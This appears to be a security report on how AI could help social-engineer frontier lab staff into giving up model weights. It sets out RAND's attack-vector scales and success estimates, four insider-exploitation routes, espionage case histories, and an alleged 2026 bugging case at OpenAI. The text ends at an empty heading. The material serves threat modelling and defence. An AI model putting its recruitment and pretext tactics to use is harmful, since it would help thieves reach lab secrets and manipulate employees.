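# AI-Enabled Social Engineering of Frontier Lab Staff to Obtain Model Weights

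## Model weights, the people who can reach them, and four ways to exploit a person

Social engineering means getting people to give up access or information by deceiving or manipulating them. Until recently, a person had to carry out every step, such as writing the letter, making the phone call or attending the conference. Language models, cloned voices and generated video can now do some of that work. Frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, have reason to worry. They hold digital files worth a great deal to a rival, a criminal group or a foreign government, and they depend on employees and suppliers who can reach those files or the systems around them.

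### What a thief would get

An AI model's weights are an enormous collection of numbers, stored in files, that determine how the model behaves. Training adjusts these numbers little by little until the model performs well. Anyone with a copy of the files and enough computing power can run the model.

Model weights cost far more to produce than to use, and RAND (2024), an American nonprofit research organization, based its case for guarding them on that gap. By the estimates it collected, training OpenAI's GPT-4 took thousands of years of processor time and cost about $78 million, while Google's Gemini Ultra cost nearly $200 million. Data and accumulated engineering techniques were additional expenses. A thief avoids all these expenses and needs only the model's architecture and the computing power to run it. The architecture is the layout of the network that the weights fill, and a thief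 might be able to infer it from the file itself. Running the model costs an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (word fragments, equivalent to about 750 words). These figures describe models from 2023 and earlier, and training has become much more demanding since. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the computing used to train frontier models grows roughly fivefold a year.

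A lab that sells access to its model over the internet keeps the weights on machines it controls, so it can monitor for abuse, refuse requests, cut off a customer or withdraw the model. It can do none of this with a stolen copy. Whoever has the copy can run the model unmonitored, train it further to remove its refusals, and duplicate the file without limit, and no court order or software update will reach every duplicate. RAND counted at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly.

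A stolen copy of a model's weights loses value over time. Sytsma (2026) points out in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* that once somebody has demonstrated a frontier capability, the cost of reproducing it tends to fall because hardware improves, algorithms become more efficient, and knowledge spreads. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that, for language models evaluated between 2012 and 2023, the computing needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, a competitor who started two years later without stealing the weights would need an eighth as much computing. The thief therefore gains mostly a head start, and how much harm they can do with it depends on what the model can do.

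### Who can reach the weights

The people who matter here are those who can copy the weights or change the rules about who can copy them, and job titles are a poor guide to who they are. Researchers, the most obvious group, train models, adjust them and run experiments on them, but RAND observes that most of that work does not require read access to the full weights. A researcher can query a model through a restricted interface without ever being able to copy its weights.

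Infrastructure engineers often have more direct access to the weights than researchers do, because they run the clusters, the storage and the encryption keys. Security staff administer permissions and monitoring, so an attacker who controls one of their accounts may be able to grant access to the weights and disable the monitoring. Executives rarely need access to the weights themselves, but they can approve exceptions and pressure others to act quickly. Experts interviewed by RAND also described "break glass" access, meaning emergency or compliance rights that bypass several layers of defense at once and are sometimes held in operations or legal departments. RAND was particularly concerned about people with this access, partly because some of them have little technical background.

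Contractors and suppliers may also have access. Labs often run models in data centers owned by cloud companies. Other firms may configure the servers, manage the cloud bill or sort through security alerts, and each of these companies has employees with their own logins. The number of people involved also grows with the number of places where the model is stored or used. RAND considered five: training, research, the lab's internal use, the public service, and copies that other organizations run on their own premises.

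RAND's experts disagreed sharply about how many people should be authorized to access the weights. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number is cut to something like the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified. Restricted interfaces ease this disagreement because they let many people use a model while few can copy it.

### Four routes through a person

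An attacker who cannot break into the machines can go through an insider, someone who has access to them. The insider may be witting, knowing that they are helping an outsider, or unwitting, because someone has deceived them. An attacker can exploit an insider in four ways, which differ in how much work the deception takes and how long it must last.

**Taking over a login.** The attacker obtains an employee's password, one-time code or active session and then acts as that employee. For example, an engineer might receive a text message during an outage, apparently from the company's help desk, follow the link and sign in. Moments later, the attacker signs in with the same details. The engineer has not touched the weights and may never learn what happened. One message can be enough, so the attacker doesn't need a lasting relationship with the employee.

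An attacker who never holds a login can **trick an employee into one harmful action** using the employee's own legitimate access. For example, someone posing as a researcher might persuade a storage contractor to share a folder with a partner company before a deadline. RAND describes a more elaborate version in which the attacker first disrupts a critical service, counting on hurried staff to connect equipment to a system that should stay isolated. Some attackers build trust first, but a single well-timed exchange can be enough.

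**Recruiting a witting source.** An attacker might target a researcher who believes that AI companies conceal too much. Posing online as a member of a transparency group that does not exist, the attacker befriends the researcher over some months, then commissions a paid essay, then asks for an internal document, and then for something bigger. This route depends on sustained contact, and intelligence services have long organized it as a cycle of finding, assessing, cultivating, recruiting, and directing a source.

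RAND argues that recruiting an employee is easier than people tend to assume. They picture a foreign officer offering cash, whom a loyal employee would turn away and report. But a recruiter can pose as anyone and claim any purpose, and so can choose a story that fits the target's convictions. For example, a recruiter might tell an employee who thinks AI is advancing too fast about a plan to slow it down. That employee would count as witting because they know they are helping an outsider, even though they are wrong about who the outsider is. Other employees help unwittingly at first, but the recruiter can later use a small favor that seemed harmless to extort them.

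**Being hired under a false identity.** The attacker applies for a job and, if hired, is a witting insider from the first day. For example, an applicant for a remote infrastructure post presents another person's documents and work history, interviews well, receives a laptop and an account, and works competently for half a year before asking for wider permissions. The persona (an invented or impersonated identity kept up over time) has to survive interviews, reference checks and ordinary meetings, so this route also needs sustained contact, though with an employer rather than one chosen target.

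### RAND's map of attackers and attacks

Much of the common vocabulary for this problem comes from RAND's 2024 study *Securing AI Model Weights*. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts, including eight senior security staff at frontier AI companies, and listed 38 attack vectors, which are techniques that directly help someone reach or steal the weights. The vectors fall into nine categories, ranging from software flaws to armed break-ins, and a real theft would usually combine several vectors.

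The four routes are spread across that list. Social engineering appears under "Compromising Existing Credentials", next to password guessing, although RAND defines it broadly enough to include getting someone to take a single harmful action. Bribery, extortion and placing candidates fall under "Human Intelligence", along with pressure on the whole organization and access granted by its leaders. Insiders have no entry of their own; RAND treats them as a kind of attacker whose threats span many of the categories. It classifies an honest employee's mistakes under whichever technique exploits them.

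The list comes with two matching scales. Operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, grades attackers by their people, time, money and infrastructure. Security level, SL1 to SL5, grades defenses by the attackers they can likely stop, so an SL3 system should hold against OC3 attackers. The standard for SL5 is worded more weakly, requiring only that a system "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most OC5 operations. In 2024, RAND judged that SL5 was not yet achievable.

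The study also estimates each vector's chance of success in a single operation. The table gives the estimates for the human vectors, with RAND's five-point scores converted back to the probabilities they represent.

| Attacker | Size of operation | Social engineering | Bribery or extortion | Candidate placement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | 40–60% | up to 20% | up to 20% |
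| OC2, opportunistic professionals | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | 60–80% | up to 20% | up to 20% |
| OC3, crime syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or one insider with few resources but real access | over 80% | 60–80% | up to 20% |
| OC4, ordinary operations by leading states | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million | over 80% | 60–80% | 40–60% |
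| OC5, top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, years, up to $1 billion | over 80% | over 80% | over 80% |

These numbers assume an average technology company with only basic protections, which a frontier lab should exceed. "Success" means a useful step toward the weights, even if the attacker never obtains them. The scores are rounded expert opinion, and RAND reports that answers on human intelligence varied widely, while answers on conventional hacking mostly agreed. Only two of the 32 interviewees specialized in insider threats, though six more came from government national security work.

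Candidate placement fits the fourth route only loosely. RAND had in mind an intelligence service that employs and trains real people, perhaps years ahead, and helps them become strong applicants. That is slow and costly, which explains the low scores for everyone below the level of a state. A borrowed identity and a coached interview may cost far less, so those scores could understate the danger from smaller groups.

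RAND's rule of thumb was to introduce protection against a technique at the lowest security level whose matching attackers have better than a 20 percent chance of using it successfully. Applied to the table, this rule puts defenses against social engineering at SL1, against bribery and extortion at SL3, and against planted candidates at SL4. RAND says that SL2 does not account for insider threats, and calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. A lab that truthfully reports SL2 may therefore still be unprotected against an employee whom someone has recruited.

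### Stealing the file and stealing the know-how

The size of model weights helps the defender. A frontier model's weights run to terabytes, so nobody can memorize them or read them out over the phone, and a security team can look for unusual transfers of that volume. A lab can also keep all copies on a few guarded servers and off laptops.

Know-how is harder to guard than weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended the 2024 framework to what they call algorithmic insights, the techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better or cheaper. These insights exist in code, documents, chat logs and people's heads, and some of the most valuable are short enough to leak through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party. Someone who steals a weight file has a working model at once, whereas someone who steals an insight can use it to build successive generations of models,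 but only with the necessary chips, data and engineers.

The later study lists 44 vectors, six of them specific to insights. Two of the six involve conversation: former employees who take knowledge with them, and elicitation, which means steering a friendly conversation so that the other person discloses something without noticing. The study's 20 experts ranked human intelligence as their chief worry. That ranking should not be applied directly to weights, because a conversation can be enough to steal an insight, but to steal weights somebody must still use a login, change a permission or move a file, which a conversation can only help bring about. An AI system that proved good at drawing out secrets would be an immediate danger to a lab's know-how, but would endanger its weights only if those secrets led to access.

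According to the table, organized groups already succeed more than four times in five when they try to take over logins at an ordinary company, so AI has little room to improve their results there. Any gain would have to come from helping amateurs, letting an attacker approach more people at once, or improving success against better-defended targets. For the single harmful action, AI's contribution may depend largely on whether a generated voice or face can pass for a colleague during a short call. Recruitment has been limited by the need for a skilled person's attention over months. If software can supply that attention, a small group might attempt what used to take a team. Hiring fraud raises a similar question about whether software can handle the documents, interviews and daily work.

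In 2024 RAND marked social engineering as a technique that could change very quickly, and noted that language models were already automating spear phishing, the sending of deceptive messages tailored to one recipient. It did not mark bribery, extortion or candidate placement this way.

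## What court cases show about how spies recruit people online and inside companies

Court papers are the most detailed public record of how a recruiter turns a stranger into a source. In several espionage cases of the past decade, the first contact came through a job site, a professional network or a dating site, and prosecutors later published messages, dates and payments. As far as those papers show, people wrote every message. The cases show which parts of recruitment required a meeting, a payment or an expert, and which involved only finding someone and writing to them, which software might take over.

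### The recruitment cycle and the usual motives

In 2021 James Olson, a former CIA counterintelligence chief, explained the recruitment cycle to an Ohio jury at the trial of Yanjun Xu, a Chinese intelligence officer. *United States v. Xu* (Davis, 2024), the appeals court's opinion, quotes Olson's view that all intelligence services "go through the same process to recruit spies".

A recruiter first looks for people who may have access to something valuable (spotting), then works out how useful they would be and what might motivate them (assessing). The recruiter then builds a relationship under a pretext, a false story that makes the requests look legitimate, often by paying for small favors (developing). Recruitment happens when the person agrees to supply things they are not allowed to share. After that, the recruiter sets tasks, pays for results and keeps the contact hidden (handling).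 These stages are less distinct in real cases. Xu asked an engineer to bring a company laptop to a meeting abroad, and Olson read the request as a move into the "producing stage", although the court papers contain no explicit invitation to spy.

Different people can handle different stages of recruitment. In *Criminal Complaint*, an FBI agent's affidavit in the Kevin Mallory case, Green (2017) explains that Chinese intelligence services use go-betweens as well as trained officers. The go-betweens pose as academics, journalists or business people, and they find and assess sources for the officers. Green adds that the services prefer to meet sources inside China and often pay for the trip.

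People's reasons for agreeing to spy are usually summarized by the acronym MICE: money, ideology, coercion and ego. It is a handy checklist, but it fits real cases only loosely. Katherine Herbig's Defense Department study of convicted American spies, *Changes in Espionage by Americans* (2008), reported that divided loyalties had become a more common motive since 1990 and that many spies had more than one motive. In the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence* in 2013, Randy Burkett proposed replacing MICE with principles from the psychology of persuasion, such as people's wish to return favors and to act consistently with what they have already done. Unlike MICE, these principles explain why a recruiter would pay for an essay that contains no secrets.

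Neither list predicts espionage well, because debt and resentment at work are common and espionage is very rare. A lab that treated every indebted employee as a suspect would nearly always be wrong.

### Fake consultancies and recruiters

Dickson Yeo, a Singaporean, was a doctoral student in public policy when he gave a talk in Beijing in 2015. People who said they represented Chinese think tanks then offered him money for political reports. Yeo came to understand that at least four of them were intelligence operatives. He refused to sign a contract with the Chinese military but kept working for them. This account comes from the Justice Department's *Statement of Offense*, which Yeo accepted as accurate. He later used paid reports to recruit others.

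Yeo's case shows that spotting potential recruits took little effort even before language models could help. In 2018 a handler told him to invent a consulting company and advertise jobs, and he gave it the name of a prominent American firm. By his account, he received more than 400 résumés, 90 percent of them from military and government personnel with security clearances, and passed the interesting ones to a handler. He also searched a professional networking site, whose algorithm soon began suggesting more contacts. He checked the suggestions almost every day and told investigators that it felt almost like an addiction.

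Assessing took conversation. Yeo's handlers told him to learn whether a target was unhappy at work, had money troubles or had children to support, and whether the two of them got on. The statement describes three recruits:

- A civilian working on the Air Force's F-35B program confided that he had money troubles. He wrote a report for Yeo and passed on information about the implications of Japan's buying the aircraft.
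- A State Department employee, unhappy at work and short of money, wrote about a serving cabinet member for $1,000 or $2,000.
- An Army officer at the Pentagon had answered the fake job advertisement. Yeo met him several times, and the officer spoke of the trauma of his tours in Afghanistan. He wrote about what an American withdrawal from Afghanistan would mean for China, for $2,000 or more.

Yeo told his recruits that the reports were for clients in Asia. They knew they were helping an outsider but did not know it was a government. Even so, the State Department employee worried that he would lose his pension if he were found out. A recruiter can use that kind of fear to pressure someone who has so far only written a paid report.

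One handler wanted the Army officer as a permanent source and promised Yeo more money for arranging it. Yeo flew to the United States in November 2019, planning to tell the officer whom he worked for and ask for classified information. Law enforcement officers stopped him at the airport, questioned him and later arrested him. The statement does not explain why they stopped him. Yeo pleaded guilty to acting as an unregistered foreign agent and received the sentence reported in the Justice Department's *Singaporean National Sentenced to 14 Months in Prison*. His case covers more than four years of patient approaches, but he never made the most important request, so it does not show how the officer would have responded.

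Kevin Mallory, who had been a covert CIA case officer and later a military intelligence officer, sent classified documents about three months after a recruiter first contacted him. He had lost his clearance in 2012, and by 2017 he was running his own consulting firm and struggling financially, according to the Washington Examiner's *Former CIA officer gets 20 years in prison for selling secrets* (2019). The approach would have looked like ordinary headhunting to an outsider. The recruiter contacted him on LinkedIn in February 2017, and phone interviews followed over several days. The recruiter then introduced a client who claimed to work for the Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences, a real think tank that the FBI believed Chinese intelligence officers also used as cover.

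Mallory flew to Shanghai in March and again in April. According to Green, Mallory told the FBI that he had written two short unclassified papers on American policy and received $10,000 on the first trip and $15,000 on the second, based on a daily consulting rate plus expenses. The client also gave him a phone for secret messages and taught him to use it. Mallory told agents that his training had made the signs of an intelligence operation easy to spot, but he went ahead anyway, so awareness alone did not protect him.

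Mallory's scheme began to fail when customs officers in Chicago found an undeclared $16,500 in his bags on his way home in April, according to the South China Morning Post's *‘My object is to be paid’*. He then asked a former colleague to arrange a meeting at a government agency, where he reported meeting people he believed were Chinese intelligence officers. In May he showed the phone to FBI agents, believing that it had erased its old messages. Some were still there, and examiners recovered more, including one in which Mallory had written "my object is to be paid for".

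FBI analysts determined that Mallory had completed the steps to send at least five classified documents, one of which could identify human sources, and that at least two had gone through. Prosecutors also had video of him scanning classified papers in a shop, according to the Justice Department's *Former CIA Officer Sentenced to Prison for Espionage*. A jury convicted him in 2018. The judge set aside two counts because prosecutors had brought them in the wrong district, then sentenced him to 20 years in 2019. An appeals court later rejected his challenge to how the trial court handled classified evidence, according to the UNC School of Government's *Case Summaries* (2022).

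The case of Korbein Schultz comes closer to recruitment by text alone. Schultz was a young Army intelligence analyst who had just received a top-secret clearance when, in mid-2022, someone contacted him through a freelance work website. The contact posed as a client from a geopolitical consulting firm and claimed to live in Hong Kong. The Justice Department's *Indictment* (2024) calls this person Conspirator A and dates the steps that followed:

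| Date in 2022 | Step |
|---|---|
| June 25 | Conspirator A asks what the war in Ukraine teaches about defending Taiwan |
| July 6 | Schultz submits a draft and receives $200 |
| July 8 | Schultz proposes a long-term partnership |
| July 12 | Conspirator A asks for documents that are not public and offers less for public ones |
| July 27 | Conspirator A offers more for "internal-only" material |
| August 2 | Conspirator A asks for exclusive documents, preferably classified |
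| August 4 | Schultz sends photographs of a restricted helicopter manual |

Schultz went from the essay question to the manual in forty days. No request was much larger than the one before it, and he proposed one of the steps himself. The price list was a large part of what persuaded him, and documents with a restricted marking were usually worth about $1,000 each. Money and ego are both evident as motives in his messages, and they are hard to separate. He joked about getting his BMW back, wished he could be the film spy Jason Bourne, and thought about moving to Hong Kong to work for the client in person.

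By October 2023 Schultz had received about 14 payments totaling roughly $42,000. The Justice Department counted at least 92 sensitive documents, which works out to less than $460 each. All of them were restricted but unclassified, according to its *U.S. Army Intelligence Analyst Pleads Guilty to Charges of Conspiracy*. Conspirator A kept asking for classified documents, but Schultz explained in March 2023 that those were harder to find. More money did not solve that problem, so the pair looked for someone with better access. Schultz had already approached a friend, an analyst at the military command that covers China, but Conspirator A dismissed the paper the friend sent as "too simple".

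Around February 2023, about seven months after the first payment, Schultz signed a memorandum acknowledging his duty to report, within 24 hours, any unauthorized person who approached him for sensitive information. His job also included training others to handle restricted documents. A duty to report might have helped when the first message arrived, but by the time Schultz signed, he could not report the client without incriminating himself.

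In May 2023, Conspirator A suggested meeting Schultz at a Formula 1 race overseas and offered a "big signing bonus". The indictment lists no meeting. That August, the two discussed the arrests of two Navy sailors for passing material to Chinese intelligence, agreed to be more careful and carried on. One of the sailors, Jinchao Wei, had sold information for $12,000 and was later sentenced to 200 months, according to the Justice Department's *Former U.S. Navy Sailor Sentenced to 200 Months for Spying for China*. Agents arrested Schultz in March 2024, though the published papers do not explain how they found him. He pleaded guilty, and a judge sentenced him to 84 months.

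### Invited talks for engineers

Xu's approach suited people who would have had little reason to sell reports to a consultancy. He was a deputy division director in the Jiangsu branch of the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service, and his job was to obtain foreign aviation technology. Between 2013 and 2018, he and his colleagues invited engineers and managers from foreign aviation companies to give talks in China, and paid their travel costs plus a fee. Before each visit, Xu met Chinese aviation experts to learn which technology to ask about. They then met the visitors, and afterwards judged how valuable the information was and decided whether to request more.

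Xu called himself Qu Hui and claimed a post at a provincial science association. In a message quoted in the Justice Department's *Indictment* (2018), he reminded a colleague that a visiting expert "does not know my true identity".

In March 2017 David Zheng, a GE Aviation engineer who specialized in composite fan blades, received a LinkedIn message from Chen Feng, who claimed to run the international exchange office of a university in Nanjing. Chen invited him to speak there. Zheng could combine the talk with a family visit, and he accepted. He warned Chen that he could not share proprietary information, but he did not tell GE about the invitation. Before leaving, he copied five export-controlled GE training files to his personal computer without permission. In China, Chen introduced him to "Qu Hui". Zheng gave his talk and came home with $3,500 and a standing invitation to return.

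GE already had many of the usual protections, including badges, confidentiality agreements, repeated staff training, and limiting proprietary information to people who needed it. An invitation to an academic talk got around most of these because it reached Zheng outside the company's systems and didn't seem to involve anything secret.

FBI agents interviewed Zheng that November, and he agreed to cooperate in exchange for a promise not to prosecute him. The FBI then took over his side of the correspondence. In January 2018 Xu asked for information on system specifications and the design process. In February the FBI, with GE's agreement, sent him a short company document with a warning label, and he replied with a list of technical questions. When he was told that some of them touched on GE's commercial secrets, Xu answered that they could discuss it in person.

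Xu next asked for a directory of the files on Zheng's work laptop, and then for the laptop itself, which Zheng was to bring on a business trip to Europe. A message that some of the files would open only on GE's network worried Xu, who asked whether this meant he would be unable to read them after taking them home.

Xu arrived in Belgium on April 1, 2018, with $7,000 in envelopes, blank memory cards and an empty hard drive, and police arrested him. His messages are an unusually complete record of how an intelligence officer escalates, but they are weak evidence of how an engineer would respond, because the FBI was directing the replies. Zheng made his own choices earlier, when he hid the invitation and copied the files within about three months of the first message.

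Some of Xu's colleagues also took visiting engineers to dinner while others hacked or copied the computers left in the engineers' hotel rooms, according to the Justice Department's *Chinese Government Intelligence Officer Sentenced to 20 Years in Prison*. At a French engine maker's plant in China, an employee whom Xu had recruited planted malware on a visiting colleague's computer. Xu also handled Ji Chaoqun, a Chinese student in Chicago who supplied background reports on at least nine people whom Chinese intelligence might recruit. Ji later joined the US Army and planned to seek a top-secret clearance, a path similar to the placed-candidate route in RAND's study.

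A jury convicted Xu on all four counts, and in 2022 a judge sentenced him to 20 years. The judge put the intended loss at about $50 million by assuming that a Chinese rival would take 1 percent of GE's commercial engine business for one year. Xu had served about six and a half years when Biden cut the sentence short, citing the national interest (*Executive Grant of Clemency*, 2024). The grant was part of an exchange for three Americans held in China, according to the Washington Examiner's *White House acknowledges three Chinese nationals granted clemency in hostage exchange deal*.

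### Twitter, Tesla and a romance by text

Saudi officials did not need a false identity to recruit Ahmad Abouammo at Twitter, because he managed the company's relations with public figures in the Middle East and handled requests from Saudi representatives as part of his job. According to prosecutors, the contact began in 2014 with routine matters such as verifying an account. He then received a luxury watch from an official and, later, at least $300,000. Abouammo looked up private details of an account critical of the Saudi government. A jury convicted him in 2022, and a judge sentenced him to 42 months in prison.

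Prosecutors also charged a colleague, Ali Alzabarah, an engineer who helped keep the site running. They allege that he met the same official in Washington in 2015 and then looked up data on more than 6,000 accounts, although his work did not require it. Twitter confronted him that December, and he left for Saudi Arabia the next day. He has not been tried. For an AI company, Alzabarah's role is the more worrying of the two, because infrastructure engineers are among the people with the most direct access to the weights.

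A far larger offer failed at Tesla. In July 2020 Egor Kriuchkov, a Russian who prosecutors said was working with a criminal group, messaged a Russian-speaking employee at the company's Nevada factory. He flew to the United States, took the employee and some friends to Lake Tahoe, and offered the employee $500,000, and later $1 million, to plant malware on Tesla's network. The employee reported the offer to Tesla, which told the FBI, and agents arrested Kriuchkov in August. He pleaded guilty in 2021, and a judge sentenced him to time served.

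The sum was more than twenty times what Schultz received over his whole career as a source. The logic of escalation suggests that small first requests work better than large bribes, but one refusal can't establish that, especially since Schultz and the Tesla employee were different people in different jobs.

David Slater, a retired Army officer, was working as a civilian at US Strategic Command when Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. He exchanged messages on a foreign dating site with someone who claimed to be a woman living in Ukraine. The correspondent mixed endearments with questions about the classified briefings he attended, and he answered some of the questions. In 2025 he pleaded guilty to conspiring to disclose national defense information. The charges did not mention any payment or meeting. The correspondent's real identity is not public, and it may not have mattered to Slater, who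 knew the persona only online.

### What needed a meeting or money

| Case | Done by text or calls | Needed a meeting or money | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yeo | Job advertisement, search for targets, first contact | Payments for reports; meetings with the Army officer; frequent meetings with his own handlers | Not public; officers stopped him at an airport |
| Mallory | Recruiter's approach, interviews, sending documents | Two trips to Shanghai, $25,000, a phone and training | Undeclared cash, then messages left on the phone |
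| Schultz | Everything on record, including the files | About $42,000, sent online | Not public |
| Xu and GE | Invitation, technical requests, file directory | A paid talk in China; a planned meeting to copy the laptop | The FBI investigated Zheng's trip and took over his messages |
| Twitter | Some requests and follow-up | Meetings, a watch, at least $300,000 | Twitter confronted Alzabarah |
| Tesla | First message | Several meetings and an offer of up to $1 million | The employee reported it |
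| Slater | Everything in the charges | Neither | Not public |

Recruiters usually made first contact by text and don't seem to have struggled at that stage. Meetings came later. Yeo used them to build rapport, Mallory's client used them to hand over equipment, and Xu needed one to copy a laptop. Schultz and Slater disclosed restricted information without any recorded meeting, which suggests that text can be enough for some people and some kinds of information. But neither man had to move anything as large as a frontier model's weights, since a few photographs of a screen can capture a manual. Someone stealing weights would face problems closer to those of Xu, who planned to copy the laptop and worried about files tied to GE's network.

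Handlers' time was scarcer than money in these cases. The first payment to Schultz was $200, and Yeo's recruits wrote for a few thousand dollars at most. But Yeo met one handler about 25 times and another 19 or 20 times, and Conspirator A spent well over a year answering messages, assigning topics and grading documents. Software that took over this work would still need a way to judge whether the material was worth paying for, which Xu relied on aviation experts to do.

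### The approaches that never reach a court

The table includes only cases that came to light, which limits what we can infer from it. It omits people who ignored a recruiter's message and sources who haven't been caught. Prosecutors also prefer cases they can prove without revealing how they learned of them, which may be why accounts so often omit how the spying was discovered. Most of the targets in the table worked for the American government or military. Cases at AI and chip companies are closer to the subject of this report, but they have the same selection bias.

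MI5, Britain's domestic intelligence service, has published figures on approaches rather than convictions. In 2021 it warned that fake profiles on LinkedIn and similar sites had approached at least 10,000 people in Britain over five years. In 2023 its director general, Ken McCallum, said Chinese spies had made covert online approaches to more than 20,000 people in Britain. In late 2025 MI5 warned members of Parliament about two supposed headhunters whose LinkedIn profiles it linked to Chinese intelligence.

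Those numbers show that the approaches are common, but not how often they work. If between one in a thousand and one in a hundred of the 20,000 went on to help, there would be 20 to 200 sources. Yeo's 400 résumés can't be used to calculate a success rate either, because two of the three recruits described in the statement came from elsewhere, and it may not list them all. There are no public figures for the share of people who reply to such messages, accept a first payment, or hand over something secret.

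## Espionage and infiltration cases at AI and chip companies

Employees of AI and chip companies appear in fewer public espionage cases than soldiers and officials do. Their cases also differ in that most involve employees accused of taking or recording secrets on their own initiative or at the request of someone they knew. The clearest attempts by strangers to trick staff at an AI company were phishing emails sent in 2024.

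### The recorder at OpenAI

On October 9, 2026, agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi engineer who had worked at OpenAI since July 2025. Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Charged With Bugging Conference Room* reports that he had been on the product team. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), published four days after the arrest, accuses him of hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room in San Francisco. He has not been tried, and the accusation remains an allegation.

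Prosecutors say the preparation began about six weeks before the device appeared, when Alfozan allegedly asked an internal OpenAI AI assistant about building addresses and meeting rooms, including the rooms' capacities and calendars. He also asked where the company usually met outside partners, according to Gioino (2026), in *FBI says an OpenAI engineer used his wife's AI chatbot*. In the last week of September, someone using a chatbot account linked to his wife asked for help building a recorder. An FBI agent connected that account to Alfozan through shared identifiers and network addresses. The complaint does not charge his wife.

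Only executives and their assistants could reserve the room, and Alfozan had no authority to use it. Meetings there often covered unpublished research, product plans, dealings with governments and the company's technical progress. On September 30, staff found the recorder in a USB port on the back of the television, wrapped in toilet paper. OpenAI concluded it had been there for about two days. The room had no camera at the time, but cameras elsewhere in the office had filmed Alfozan nearby on ten days that month, including for about four hours on September 28.

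OpenAI went to the FBI, and by October 5 the room had a camera, which filmed Alfozan that afternoon looking behind the television. Staff had found the device five days earlier, although some later news reports say this footage shows him planting it. He left a bag in a printer room the same day. Security staff opened the bag and found his wallet, his ID and a second, similar recorder, which they removed. Alfozan later told the company that someone had stolen several items from the bag. His list of those items, which Gioino quotes, does not include a recorder.

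The evidence of a Saudi connection comes mainly from a memo in which prosecutors asked the court to keep Alfozan in jail. ABC News' *OpenAI employee arrested for listening device communicated with Saudi royal, feds say* (2026) reports that throughout 2025 and 2026 he exchanged WhatsApp messages with a member of the Saudi royal family, whom prosecutors have not named. This person told him about a new Saudi AI initiative, repeatedly tried to recruit him for it and asked when he would leave OpenAI. Alfozan answered that he would stay until his stock vested. Investigators also found a note titled "Riyadh tasks", which mentioned an apartment, a job for his wife and a Saudi passport for his son.

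Alfozan had a one-way ticket to Saudi Arabia for October 12, at the start of his parental leave. After his arrest, his wife and infant son left in business-class seats that prosecutors say a Saudi military official paid for, according to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*.

These facts could fit either an engineer collecting secrets for a future employer or one who planned to move home and made recordings for his own reasons. News outlets that have described the filings report that the royal offered a job, but they quote no request for recordings. Prosecutors have charged Alfozan with a single violation of the Wiretap Act, a federal law, and a conviction could bring a sentence of at most five years. They have not charged him with acting for a foreign government.

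The court has reversed its decision once on whether to jail the engineer until trial. On October 19, Judge Alex Tse ordered him held because of a "significant" risk that he would not appear, according to Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026). Prosecutors had pointed out that the Saudi consulate offered to work with a bail bonds firm to help fund his release, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Accused of Bugging Executive Conference Room Ordered Held Pending Trial* (2026).

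His lawyer, David Rizk, tried again in November, writing that prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that Alfozan was stealing trade secrets or acting as an unregistered Saudi agent. Prosecutors replied that Rizk was wrong to presume their investigation was complete, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026). On November 24 Tse agreed to release Alfozan on a $1 million bond with an ankle monitor. Alfozan was to pay half, and three longtime friends guaranteed the rest, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026). Tse cited insufficient evidence that Alfozan had spied for the Saudi government, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*.

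The next day, prosecutors asked the court to revoke Alfozan's release. They now say that investigators found dozens of recordings of meetings and conversations, including at least one with representatives of a foreign government, and that many may contain trade secrets. They also say that Alfozan had AI-generated transcripts of some recordings, sorted by date and content. Focal News reported these details in *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026). *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government* (Moon, 2026) reports that prosecutors also allege he uploaded files to Dropbox and photographed confidential ones.

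The case was narrower in October, when examiners could not recover any files from the device's memory card and nobody knew whether it had captured a conversation. The later claim, if it holds up, matters more than the device itself because it would mean that the recording had worked, perhaps for some time, before anyone looked behind the television. Alfozan's lawyer says Alfozan has obeyed his release conditions and will not flee. KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* reported that a federal judge was due on December 3 to hear the motion to revoke his release.

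OpenAI, which fired Alfozan, said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. The case concerns recorded leadership meetings, which could still reveal research directions, a kind of know-how that labs find harder to guard than a large file. The recordings could also help someone write a convincing pretext later, because executives in private meetings name projects, partners and the people who approve things.

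Alfozan allegedly used an internal AI assistant to find the room, a chatbot to help build the recorder, and AI software to transcribe the recordings. Nobody alleges that an AI persona deceived or recruited him. The internal assistant is the tool most relevant to other labs. An employee who wanted to know where executives met their partners would once have had to ask colleagues, who might have wondered why. An assistant connected to office information lets the employee find out without asking them. It also leaves a record of the questions, which the FBI later quoted in this case. It is not publicly known whether anyone at OpenAI noticed those questions before the recorder was found.

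The New York Times reported in 2024 that a hacker had entered an OpenAI employee forum early in 2023 and copied details of discussions about the company's technology. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds its models. How the hacker got in is not public, so the incident can't be counted as social engineering.

### Linwei Ding and Google's data centers

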